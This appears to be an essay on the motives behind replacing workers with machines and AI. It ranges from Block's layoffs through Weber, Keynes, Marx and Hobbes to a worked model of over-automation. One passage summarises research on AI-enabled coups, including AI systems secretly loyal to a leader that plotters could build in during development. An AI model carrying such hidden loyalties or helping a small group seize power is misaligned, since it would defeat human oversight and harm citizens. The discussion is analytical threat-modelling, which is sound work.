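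Later results have not settled the dispute. In August, Dorsey said Block was developing products faster than before, as Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Spending on product development was only 11% lower, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026), which also mentioned a reported second round of layoffs that year. Most likely, AI made some of the February cuts possible, and the weak share price and earlier over-hiring, which Dorsey admitted, made them larger.

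Investors had reason to welcome the cuts under either explanation. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the next day, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, although the company had also raised its profit forecast. Block belongs to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so people saving for retirement through funds that track it gained a little, whether or not they wanted anyone to lose a job. A chief executive who expects such a reaction has an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI, since investors are likely to prefer a company ahead in technology to one that hired too many people.

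Dorsey wrote that most companies would soon make similar changes and that he would rather act now than "be forced into it reactively". Like the Athenian envoys in Thucydides, he appealed to necessity, though it had not yet arrived. Block was profitable and could have kept more of its staff for longer, so immediate survival doesn't explain the timing. Greed might, but so might a sincere belief that a smaller company would serve its customers and owners better. Block gave those who left at least 20 weeks' salary, six months of healthcare and $5,000, which could reflect concern for them or for the morale of those who stayed.

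If the critics are right, many of these people lost their jobs for the sake of profit, but not to machines. Block may not be unusual. Angelo cites a January 2026 report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives blamed on AI resulted from over-hiring. He also cites a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that AI had not yet had any major effect on their firms' operations. Counts of AI layoffs that rely on what executives say may therefore overstate how many people machines have displaced.

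## The drive for productivity: inborn or learned?

When Jack Dorsey cut Block's staff, he said that a smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. Someone could want such gains for their own sake. The *drive for productivity* is a lasting wish to produce ever more, even after the producer has enough. It differs from greed, which a thief can satisfy without producing anything. An owner with this drive would buy a machine that doubled her output even if she meant to give the profits away, and the workers it replaced would still lose their jobs. If the drive is inborn, people everywhere should show it, so finding societies without it would suggest that it is learned.

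### Weber's mower

The German sociologist Max Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argued that people learn the drive for productivity. He began by ruling out greed as the source of modern capitalism, because greed is "as old as the history of man" and modern capitalism is not. He even thought greed was fiercer where capitalism was least developed, and gave the Neapolitan cab driver as an example. His evidence for that comparison was weak, since he told readers that anyone could find it out for himself.

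Weber thought the new element was a belief that people have a duty to work and to increase their capital without limit. He quoted Benjamin Franklin's advice that a man who can earn ten shillings a day, but idles for half of it, has thrown away five shillings. The merchant Jacob Fugger had earlier told a retired associate that he wanted to keep making money as long as he could. Weber treated this as Fugger's personal inclination, but he read Franklin's advice as a moral rule. Some people evidently had the drive before anyone preached it, so Weber's argument is about how it became a common standard.

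Weber's best-known evidence comes from the harvest. A farmer who wants his crop in before the weather turns pays his mowers by the acre and raises the rate to make them work faster, but Weber described a man who responded to the higher rate by slowing down.

| Rate per acre | Acres mowed per day | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 2½ | 2½ marks |
| 1¼ marks, if he had worked harder | 3 | 3¾ marks |
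| 1¼ marks, as he actually worked | 2 | 2½ marks |

Weber describes a mower who wanted 2½ marks a day because that was what he was used to living on. The higher the rate per acre, the less he needed to mow, so at 2 marks an acre he would have stopped after an acre and a quarter. Weber concluded that people "by nature" want to live as they are used to living and to earn enough for that, not to earn more and more.

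By the same formula, a farmer could get more work out of the man by paying him less per acre. At 0.80 marks an acre, he would have to mow just over three acres to earn the same amount. According to Weber, employers tried this for centuries, but it failed wherever the work needed skill, close attention or expensive machinery that a careless worker could damage.

The mower's contentment would not have protected his job. To cut 100 acres a day, the farmer would need 40 such men at the old rate and 50 at the new one, which would raise his daily wage bill from 100 marks to 125. If he could not find ten more men, he would have a stronger reason to buy a mowing machine.

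Weber did not say who the mower was or how many others behaved like him, only that employers met the problem with "surprising frequency". The example still counts against the view that all people want to produce as much as they can. But it does not show that people's wants are fixed, because the mower's target was a matter of custom, which can change.

### From duty to compulsion

Weber argued that Protestant preachers brought about the change. Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century English minister, taught that wasting time was a grave sin and that even the rich must work. If God showed a Christian a lawful way to earn more and he chose a less profitable one, Baxter taught, he was refusing to be God's steward. The preachers also condemned luxury, so their followers tended to save and invest what they earned. Weber thought that only a long education could produce this attitude to work, which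 he called "by no means a product of nature". In the eighteenth century, English workmen destroyed the tools of Methodist colleagues, and Weber believed they did so mainly because the Methodists were too willing to work.

He also described how the attitude spread to people who did not share the belief. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, a merchant in parts of the European textile trade might work five or six hours a day buying cloth from peasant weavers and then go to the tavern. At some point a young man from one of the merchant families would start to choose his weavers carefully, supervise them closely, visit his customers in person and lower his prices. Merchants who did not copy him went out of business, though often nobody had installed a mechanical loom.

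The other merchants gave up their afternoons because of a rival, and such competition can put pressure on owners of any character. Weber wrote, "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." If he was right, the drive for productivity helped start the process but no longer has to be widespread for it to continue.

### Florence and Prussia

In his foreword to the 1930 translation of Weber, the English historian R. H. Tawney objected that Venice and Florence had plenty of capitalist spirit in the fourteenth century, long before Protestantism. He added that Calvin's Geneva strictly controlled business, and that Calvinists accepted free enterprise only generations later, perhaps because the economy had changed.

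Weber had already addressed Florence, arguing that its bankers pursued profit while their Church at best tolerated it, and that rich men left conscience money when they died. But if people could build the leading money market of their time while feeling guilty about profit, capitalism may not have depended on their believing it was right. His evidence from America is stronger. By 1632, people were already complaining about New Englanders' calculating pursuit of profit, although preachers had founded their colonies for religious reasons. Capitalism developed much less in the southern colonies, which large capitalists had founded to make money.

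In *Was Weber Wrong?*, the economists Becker and Woessmann (2009) propose an explanation of Protestant prosperity that doesn't depend on a special attitude toward work. Martin Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, so Protestant towns and rulers opened schools, and people could also use their reading skills in business. Becker and Woessmann tested this explanation by comparing 452 late nineteenth-century Prussian counties, which all had much the same laws.

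Protestant counties might have been richer for some older reason. Becker and Woessmann therefore used each county's distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, to isolate the effect of religion. The Reformation had spread from Wittenberg roughly in circles, and they found no link between a place's distance from the town and its development before 1517. By this method, literacy was 18.9 percentage points higher in an all-Protestant county than in an all-Catholic one. Income tax per head, their main measure of prosperity, was 0.59 marks higher, or about 30% of the average. The difference in literacy could account for 0.46 of those 0.59 marks, and for all of the Protestant lead in the share of people working outside farming.

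These results leave less for hard work and thrift to explain, but they don't rule them out. The estimates are imprecise, and Becker and Woessmann acknowledge that Protestantism could still have had substantial effects in other ways. Prussia was also a weak test of Weber's theory, because most of its Protestants were Lutherans (94% of church members shortly before the Protestant churches there merged in 1817). Weber thought Lutherans learned to accept their lot in life, while Calvinists and Puritans learned to improve it.

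Weber's claim that Protestant belief made regions rich is therefore doubtful. But he also observed that people in different times and places have held quite different views about how much work is enough, and this observation does not depend on that claim. If Becker and Woessmann are right, the Protestant advantage still came from something people learned, namely reading.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

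If people stop working once they have enough, rising wages should eventually give them a great deal of free time. The English economist John Maynard Keynes predicted this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and thought people might then work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week.

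This forecast did not require people to be as easily satisfied as the mower. If hourly pay rises eightfold, someone who used to work 40 hours a week can earn her old weekly pay in 5 hours, or three times as much in 15.

Keynes thought people would keep working at all mainly because idleness would make them miserable. He called this need to be occupied "the old Adam" and expected it to last for ages. He also thought nature gave almost everyone some "purposiveness", a habit of caring more about the distant results of an action than about the action itself. But he regarded the praise of money-making as a moral attitude about two hundred years old, which societies kept up because it helped them accumulate capital. Once they had enough, he expected them to see the love of money as a possession for what it was, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Weber expected much less from a change in morals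 because he thought the economy would compel people to work long after they stopped believing it was their duty.

Incomes have grown faster than Keynes predicted. Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of essays by economists, cite a calculation by Fabrizio Zilibotti that average incomes grew by 2.9% a year over half a century, enough to quadruple. At that rate, they would rise 17-fold in a hundred years.

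Working hours have fallen a long way, but not to the fifteen a week Keynes expected. In 1870, workers in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, according to Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020). By the 2010s, Germans worked fewer than 1,500, a fall of nearly 60%. Hours in the United States have fallen by 43% since 1870, but not much since the mid-twentieth century, as Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023) points out. Hours in wealthy countries have recently ranged from 1,300 to 1,800 a year, according to HumanProgress' *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years*. That is 25 to 35 a week, about twice Keynes's figure.

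He also expected working hours to fall faster than they had been. Pecchi and Piga put the decline between 1870 and 1930 at almost 30%. If hours had kept falling at that rate from 3,000 a year in 1870, the average in 2030 would be about 1,160 a year, or 22 a week.

The long series has two weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) explains that the figures before 1938 mainly cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those since 1950 cover all workers, so some of the fall may come from counting part-time workers whom the older figures left out. The averages are also per worker, not per person, so they do not show that many women have taken paid jobs. Even so, a population with an unlimited wish to produce would hardly have halved its working year while its pay was rising.

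### Why hours did not fall further

One explanation is that people kept finding new things to want. Keynes's contemporaries had no home computers and could not buy most of today's medicine. In the mower's terms, the daily target rose with the rate. This must be part of the answer, but Germans can buy the same goods as Americans and work much less. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, Richard Freeman estimates that employed Americans worked 30% more hours a year than employed people in France and Germany.

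Rivalry over status could keep working hours long even if nobody invented anything new. Keynes admitted that the wish to feel superior to others may be insatiable, but he gave it little weight in his forecast. Robert Frank, another contributor to the collection, replies that few people consciously try to outdo their neighbours, yet everyone judges quality by what other people have. For example, parents who want a house near a good school must outbid other parents. If they all work an extra hour a day to pay for it, prices rise and mostly the same families get the houses.

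Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s because of inequality, with the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since then. People whose pay has barely risen cannot work less without living worse. That does not explain why well-paid Americans now work longer than badly paid ones, which Freeman calls a reversal of the historical pattern. He suggests that inequality also raises the reward for getting ahead, so ambitious people work more hours.

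Employers may also prefer long hours. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour in wages and $12,000 a year in insurance, training and office space, however long she works. One person working 2,000 hours costs $72,000. Two people working 1,000 hours each cost $84,000 for the same amount of work. The employer will advertise the full-time job, and an applicant who would take half the hours for half the pay may not find anyone offering that. If she takes the full-time job, her long hours are weak evidence of how much she wants to work.

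Freeman and Edmund Phelps think Keynes underestimated how much people enjoy their jobs. Freeman notes that roughly half of American workers have dated someone from the office, and Phelps argues that people need new problems to solve. They may well be right, but people can want company or a challenge, both of which they could find in a chess club, without wanting to produce more.

### What people share and what they learn

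Comparisons between countries also count against a fixed, inborn drive. In South Korea, working hours rose dramatically between 1950 and 1980 and have fallen since the mid-1980s, according to Our World in Data. Human nature could not have changed that fast. In 1870, workers in Catholic Colombia, Uruguay and Brazil worked about as many hours as those in the mainly Protestant United States. Long hours alone are therefore weak evidence of a work ethic, since poor people may have to work them to eat.

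People who can live well without working seem to work less. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, also writing in Pecchi and Piga's collection, mention reports that citizens of some Gulf states who live mainly on oil revenue work three or four hours a day, close to Keynes's forecast. This is hearsay, but it fits their explanation. Higher hourly pay lets people afford more free time, but it also means they lose more in wages for each hour they take off. Oil revenue lets them afford more free time without raising the wages they give up.

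People everywhere probably want gain, dislike needless effort, need some occupation and care how they compare with others. How much they consider enough, and whether they are ashamed to stop there, depends much more on where and when they grow up. A trait of human nature must be widespread and not merely taught, so the wish to produce without limit does not qualify, although some people, like Fugger, may be born with more of it than others.

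Teaching people to want less might not save their jobs, however. Keynes defined technological unemployment as the result of finding ways to save labour faster than new uses for it, and many new uses come from people wanting more. The translation agency, for example, would need all ten translators full-time only if customers ordered more translations, and customers content with what they have wouldn't order more.

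## Power: machines as obedient substitutes for people

In "Of the Difference of Manners", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that all people have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He wrote that they seek more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, and not always because they hope for greater pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power.

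The *drive for power* here means a lasting wish to control what other people do. If Hobbes is right, much of it depends on the situation, because a ruler with no enemies would have less reason to seek more control. But he did not think safety would end it. He wrote that kings who have secured their position by laws and wars go on to want something else, such as flattery or fame from new conquests.

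### What obedience is worth

Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak documents. Anyone who depends on them has to pay, persuade or frighten them. None of this is necessary with a machine, so someone who wants control may prefer one even when it costs more than a person.

Suppose a machine can make the worker's 20,000 units a year for $3.30 each instead of $3.00. An owner who cares only about profit might still buy it if strikes would otherwise cost her enough. If there is a one in ten chance each year of a strike that would cost her $40,000 per worker, the risk costs her an average of $4,000 per worker a year, or 20 cents a unit. She would pay up to $3.20 a unit for a machine that cannot strike. To buy it at $3.30, she must also value control for its own sake at 10 cents a unit or more, which is at least $2,000 a year.

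An observer who saw her buy the machine at $3.20 might conclude that she loved power, although she had only compared costs. If machines keep getting cheaper, a taste for control, like kindness, mostly affects when owners buy them. If the cost falls by 20% a year, an owner without that taste will buy the $3.30 machine about seven weeks later than an owner with it.

### Marglin and Landes on the factory

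The economist Stephen Marglin argued in "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974) that employers built the first factories to gain control over workers. Before then, many merchants used the putting-out system, in which they supplied materials to people who spun or wove at home. These home workers decided when and how hard to work, and some stole material. Marglin pointed out that early factories often used the same spinning jennies and handlooms as home workers. In his view, the factories succeeded because an overseer could make people work longer and steal less.

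Suppose a weaver makes a yard of cloth an hour and works 30 hours a week at home. In a factory with the same loom, the overseer makes him work 60. He produces twice as much only because he works twice as long, so the factory is no more efficient. The owner still gains if he pays the weaver less than twice as much per week. In a later essay, *Knowledge and Power* (1984), Marglin restated the thesis for the division of work into small tasks, which he said owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to efficiency that benefited everyone.

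The historian David Landes replied in 1986 with "What Do Bosses Really Do?". He agreed that employers wanted more control, but argued that this was not enough, because home production was so cheap that factories could not beat it until they had powered machines. He thought the new machines were so efficient that mill owners would have used them even if labour had cost more. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, compared the two accounts and criticised both.

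Berg objected that Landes made the machines' success look too inevitable. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 spinning jennies and France fewer than 900, although the machine's advantages were easy to see in both countries. She also questioned his claim that the early textile machines met almost no resistance. Rioters attacked ten factories in 1779, including a mill in which the inventor Richard Arkwright was a partner.

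She objected that Marglin treated the factory as a means of control but overlooked the machine. Karl Marx had argued that an employer can discipline workers through the machine itself, which intensifies their work and weakens their strikes. An employer has to contend with a craftsman's insubordination as long as production depends on his skill, but can replace him more easily once a machine does the skilled work.

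Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine patented in 1769, shows how a wish for control can influence which machines people use. The original was small and hand-cranked, and a historian whom Berg quotes thinks people could have used it at home. Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. The historian suspects Arkwright wanted to stop people from copying the frame in their cottages. By the time he lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using it on a small scale.

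If that is right, Arkwright sought control over copies of his machine to profit from it, and spinners lost the chance to use it at home as a result. The employers in Marglin's account also wanted control mainly because it let them keep more of the proceeds. Even if his account is correct, it is better evidence that control was profitable than that employers loved power, since an owner who disliked giving orders would have had the same reason to hire an overseer.

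### Why numerical control won

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. In the 1940s, when skilled machinists still guided these tools by hand, engineers developed two ways of automating the work. The historian Noble (1979) argued in *Social choice in machine design* that managers' wish for control influenced which one was adopted.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine could then replay the tape to make identical parts. The firm still needed the machinist's skill to make each new recording.

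With *numerical control*, a programmer used the engineering drawing to describe the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutting tool and converted it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. In theory, the firm no longer needed a machinist to decide how to cut the part. Noble cited the sociologist Earl Lundgren, who surveyed larger metalworking firms in the late 1960s and found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office.

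Noble later made the case at greater length in *Forces of Production* (1984). According to its publisher's summary, firms rejected equally promising methods because those methods left control with skilled workers. EBSCO, a reference publisher, also lists greater management control among the reasons numerical control became standard, but adds that the method solved the problem of automating general-purpose machine tools.

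That challenge was probably a large part of the explanation. A recording can repeat only what a machinist can cut. John Parsons, who conceived of numerical control, was trying to make helicopter rotor blades and aircraft wings with contours that were very hard to machine accurately. The US Air Force wanted software that could move a tool along up to five axes, and programs that contractors across the country could exchange. A manager who had no conflict with his machinists could have chosen numerical control for such work.

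The Air Force also covered much of the cost. Between 1949 and 1959 it spent at least $62 million to develop the technology and transfer it to industry. Up to 1953, only one machine-tool builder had been interested enough to invest its own money. From 1955 the Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories, and it paid the suppliers to learn to use them. A manager who wanted control over machinists could now get it largely at public expense, so his purchase is weak evidence of how much he would have paid for it himself.

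In a 1984 interview with Multinational Monitor, Noble cited a study which found that direct labour made up about 10% of the cost of metalworking, while 80% of engineering effort went into reducing it. He found this suspicious, since even a factory with no direct labour would save only about a tenth of its costs. The gap suggests that managers wanted more than lower wages. But they may have wanted power to protect profits rather than for its own sake, since a few machinists on strike can stop a whole plant and cost it far more than their pay.

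B. Kuttner, the president of a company that supplied systems to toolmakers, disputed Noble's argument in a letter to The New York Review of Books that year. He wrote that most users were small workshops, which chose numerical control because it suited batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. Smaller batches were still worth making by hand, and larger ones justified a specialised machine. He had never seen a workshop adopt numerical control successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge of it. In his experience, machinists gained skill because they now planned the cutting in the abstract.

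Kuttner had a commercial interest in the technology, and some of his figures were doubtful. He said about 90% of the machines were in small workshops. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that in 1983, 60% of the machines were in plants with more than a hundred employees. But Fallows also thought Noble had overstated how far automation deprives workers of skill, and he expected Kuttner's description to become more typical as prices fell and small workshops bought more machines.

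Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* reported that it was hard to predict whether numerical control or conventional machining would be better for a particular part, and that firms ultimately decided by profitability. Where costs are close, a modest preference for control over workers could determine the choice. Noble's evidence is strongest for large aircraft suppliers, which had public money and separate programming offices. It is weak for a workshop with eight employees, whose owner may have been a machinist himself.

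Even in the large firms, managers still depended on people. They needed programmers, who can also resign or ask for more money. The Air Force's standard programming language required such skilled programmers and such large computers that it caused the aircraft companies years of trouble. The machinists lost control over the work, but some of that control passed to other employees.

### Police, soldiers and officials

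A government that fears its own people has a similar problem. It needs police officers to identify protesters, and some officers may sympathise with the protesters. Cameras with facial-recognition software can identify them instead, although officers still have to make the arrests.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined records of local unrest in China with data on government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases affected later protests, the economists used the weather, which makes people more or less likely to gather outdoors, because places that buy the technology may differ from other places in many ways. Weather that usually brought more unrest had a weaker effect where the authorities had already bought more of the technology.

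This fits Hobbes's account well, because officials sought more control when their position looked less secure. Savings on wages don't easily explain the purchases, since they followed protests. But the purchases are weak evidence about the officials' characters. A local official who disliked surveillance might have bought the cameras because his superiors would punish him for another protest. The study also covers only one country and one technology, and cameras may make police more effective without replacing any officers.

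AI could eventually do much more of the work that rulers need other people to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and many attempts fail because too few cooperate. If AI systems could do these jobs, plotters would need to persuade fewer people.

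Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each is 80% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten will do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side they expect to win. But they show why replacing a few key people could matter more than replacing thousands of clerks.

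Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or a company's leader. They also consider secret loyalties, which someone could build into a system during development and which might stay hidden even after an army had adopted it. Their third concern is that a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

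Their argument concerns the future, and it depends on machines that are both capable and obedient to the plotters. Developers could instead build military AI that refuses unlawful orders, which might make it harder for a would-be dictator to command than conscripts. The argument rests mainly on the drive for power, since a general who doesn't want to rule will not attempt a coup however obedient his machines are. But the drive can cause great harm even if it is strong in only a few people, and once a state no longer needs its citizens' work or consent, they have little means of resisting.

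### Rulers and managers who prefer people

Fear of losing power has also led rulers to block machines. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that governments before the Industrial Revolution often opposed machines that replaced workers, because people without work might riot. Rulers would have gained little from the machines and could have lost power.

The best-known example is William Lee, an English clergyman who invented a knitting frame in 1589. The usual story is that Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the frame would make beggars of her poor subjects by taking their work. The story is doubtful, since its familiar versions date from long after both had died. In another version, she was disappointed that the frame made coarse woollen stockings instead of silk ones. Even if she did object that her subjects would lose work, she may have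 felt compassion for them, feared disorder, or both.

By the late eighteenth century, powerful people in England were more likely to defend machines. After the riots of 1779, someone at Arkwright's mill at Cromford wrote in a letter, quoted by Berg, that 1,500 small arms, a battery of cannon and over 500 spears were ready to defend it. The writer said that all the gentlemen of the neighbourhood supported Arkwright, and that five or six thousand men could assemble within an hour. Many of these men had wives and children who worked at the mill. The gentlemen may have wanted to keep their position as much as Elizabeth did, but they had allies whose income depended on the machines.

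Some people want subordinates because they enjoy having power over them. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that human pride makes people love to domineer and hate having to persuade their inferiors. He thought that slave labour was more expensive than free labour, but that masters would generally prefer slaves wherever the law allowed it and the crop was profitable enough to cover the cost. Sugar planters could afford slaves more easily than corn farmers could. On Smith's account, the love of power led masters to choose a more expensive form of human labour.

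A manager with forty subordinates may feel the same way on a smaller scale. If he enjoys their deference, he loses something when software replaces thirty of them, even if the remaining work goes more smoothly. His enjoyment can delay the switch to a machine, just as another manager's kindness does, but only while his superiors allow it and the firm can afford it. He may also be protecting his salary, because some firms pay managers more if they supervise more people.

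The drive for power therefore speeds up displacement when someone fears that the people doing a task he wants done will refuse, and a sufficiently obedient machine is available at a price that he or somebody else will pay. It slows displacement when the people who would lose their work could threaten him, or when he enjoys commanding them. An insecure ruler might ban a knitting frame because unemployed knitters could riot, but buy cameras to identify any who did.

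## Competition between firms: why well-meaning owners also replace workers

An owner who is neither greedy nor fond of giving orders may still replace her workers because her rivals have replaced theirs. *Competitive pressure* is the threat of losing customers, capital, territory or office to rivals who automate more. If that threat is strong enough, her workers lose their jobs whatever her character.

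### Marx on good and ill will

Marx made this argument about working hours in *Capital* (1867). In the chapter on the working day, he wrote that employers were ruining their workers' health, but that this did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition forced them all to act the same way. Earlier in the chapter, an imagined worker grants that his employer may be a model citizen who belongs to a society for preventing cruelty to animals, but still demands a shorter day "without any appeal to your heart".

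Marx also wrote of the capitalist's "greed for surplus-labour", meaning labour beyond what workers must do to earn their own keep. He thought this greed varied with economic conditions and became boundless only when people produced mainly for sale, since an estate that produces for its own use eventually has enough. He claimed that slavery in the American South was milder while plantations produced mostly for local use, and that planters worked some enslaved people to death within seven years once cotton exports became vital.

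The claim about the earlier period is doubtful, because Virginia's planters had exported tobacco since the seventeenth century. The example also doesn't separate competition from temptation, because a world market gave planters more rivals and the greedy ones much more to gain.

A footnote in the same chapter contains better evidence. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law on children's working hours, saying that competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. This is more credible than an employer merely blaming competition, because the firms asked for a rule that would bind them too. They may also have hoped that the law would cost their smaller rivals more.

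People often confuse two arguments for Marx's conclusion. One describes a game in which every owner wants profit, and each gains by automating beyond the level they would choose if they decided together. The other describes selection, in which owners may want anything, but the firms that automate grow while the rest shrink.

### A game between ten firms

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) discusses "The AI Layoff Trap", a paper by two economists. He regards it as a restatement of Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. In the paper's model, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then have less to spend on what the firm and its rivals sell.

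| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Wage for one task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| *s = w − c* | Saving from automating the task | 0.70 |
| *λ* | Share of workers' income that they spend on the sector's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | Share of lost wages that workers replace through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| *ℓ = λ(1 − η)w* | Spending that the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
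| *k* | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises as it automates more | 1 |
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |
| *α* | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | To be found |

The firms are identical and share the sector's sales equally. Each therefore keeps the whole saving from its own automation but bears only a tenth of the lost spending.

Suppose each of the ten firms in a sector has automated 35% of its tasks. Automating one more task saves a firm 0.70 in wages, costs it 0.35 to fit into its work, and removes 0.35 of spending from the sector. If the firms decided together, they would stop there, because they would gain nothing by automating the next task. A firm that decides alone counts only its own share of the lost spending, 0.035, so it gains 0.315 from the next task. It keeps automating until fitting in one more task costs 0.665.

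In symbols, the two choices are:

- each firm deciding alone: *α = (s − ℓ/N) / k* = 0.70 − 0.035 = 66.5%
- all firms deciding together: *α = (s − ℓ) / k* = 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%

The lost spending that falls on rivals is an *externality*, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others and that the party therefore does not consider when choosing. The extra 31.5 percentage points are *over-automation*, automation beyond the level the firms would choose if they could decide together.

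Compared with a sector where nobody automates, a firm's profit per task changes by its saving, *sα*, minus its cost of integrating the AI, *kα²/2*, and minus its share of the lost spending. That share is *ℓ* times the average automation rate of all ten firms.

| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

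Each of the ten firms gains 0.061 per task if all restrain themselves, but only 0.012 if none does. A firm that restrains itself alone loses 0.038 per task, because it suffers from its rivals' layoffs and gives up part of its own saving. Its restraint also helps its rivals, whose gain rises from 0.012 to about 0.023. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody defected.

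Workers lose more than owners. Their income per task, including what they earn or receive elsewhere, falls from 1 to about 0.76 when firms automate 35% of tasks, and to about 0.53 when they automate 66.5%. Over-automation costs workers another 0.22 per task and owners 0.05. Greed, which Gandhi blamed, explains this poorly, because greedy owners who could act together would automate less.

But Ganz's comparison with Marx is only partly right. Raising automation from 35% to 66.5% gains the firm about 0.05 per task in both columns of the table. Its rivals' automation lowers its profit but gives it no additional reason to automate, and it would choose 66.5% even if all nine rivals held back. In this version of the model, the owner is tempted to automate more than she is forced to. Whether she can resist depends on how much profit she started with. If she was earning 0.20 per task, she still earns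 0.162 if she holds back, and she can keep her workers as long as she is content with that.

### Monopolists and crowded markets

The same formulas imply that a monopolist automates less than firms with many competitors, because all the lost spending comes out of its own sales.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
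| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 |

Most of the increase comes with the first few rivals. A second firm adds 17.5 percentage points, while going from ten firms to a hundred adds about three. Breaking up a monopoly could therefore eliminate many more jobs than letting another ten firms into a crowded market, at least through lost spending.

The number of firms matters most when AI saves very little. Suppose it saves only 0.05 per task but takes no effort to integrate, so that *k* is zero. With seven firms or fewer, nobody automates, because each firm would lose at least as much in sales as it saved. With eight, each firm loses slightly less than 0.044 in sales for each task it automates and saves 0.05. All eight then automate everything, and each ends up 0.30 per task worse off than if none had automated. An owner would need very little goodwill to refuse a gain of less than a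 cent on a one-dollar task, but her refusal alone would not stop the other seven.

A monopolist holds back from automating only if its own workers, or people who live on their wages, buy what it sells. Workers who make parts for aircraft engines don't buy those parts, so for their employer *λ* is zero. It loses no sales by dismissing them, and it automates 70% of tasks whether it has a hundred rivals or none. A *λ* of 0.5 is high for a single industry and would better suit the shops and services of an isolated town.

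The Layoff Trap replies that a model of one sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less in every other sector. That is true, but a monopolist in one sector has no reason to consider losses in the others. Firms across the whole economy would therefore have to decide together.

### What the model assumes

The model shows that owners with ordinary motives can end up with an outcome that none of them wants. It cannot show that motives make no difference, because it assumes that owners seek profit. In the example, a profit-seeking owner with no rivals would still automate 35% of tasks because AI is cheaper than people, and competition adds another 31.5 percentage points.

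The basic version also holds wages fixed. In practice, dismissed workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages may fall, which makes replacing people less worthwhile. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.80, each firm would automate about 47% of its tasks, while firms deciding together at that wage would automate 22%. The gap between the two would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to about 25. It disappears only when wages fall nearly to the cost of the machine, and then people keep their jobs but can buy little with their pay.

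The basic version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, their purchases would replace some of the sales that firms lose when workers spend less. Each firm would then automate 63.6% of its tasks instead of 66.5%, so the assumption makes little difference to the result.

Better AI makes the over-automation worse. If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm that automates more than its rivals also takes some of their customers. Every firm tries this, so the gains cancel out, but the extra automation remains. This version is closer to Marx's account, because rivals can now take customers from an owner who holds back. But prices fall as output rises, so buyers get more for each dollar. The paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare counts money incomes but not this benefit, so more productive AI could make people better off overall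 even as over-automation grows.

New firms do not solve the problem either, since they usually leave each firm bearing a smaller share of the lost spending. But where AI is easy to fit in, as in the example with seven firms, an eighth may stay out because its arrival would trigger full automation and it could not then recover its entry costs. The seven then keep their workers, but their customers go without the extra choice an eighth firm would have offered.

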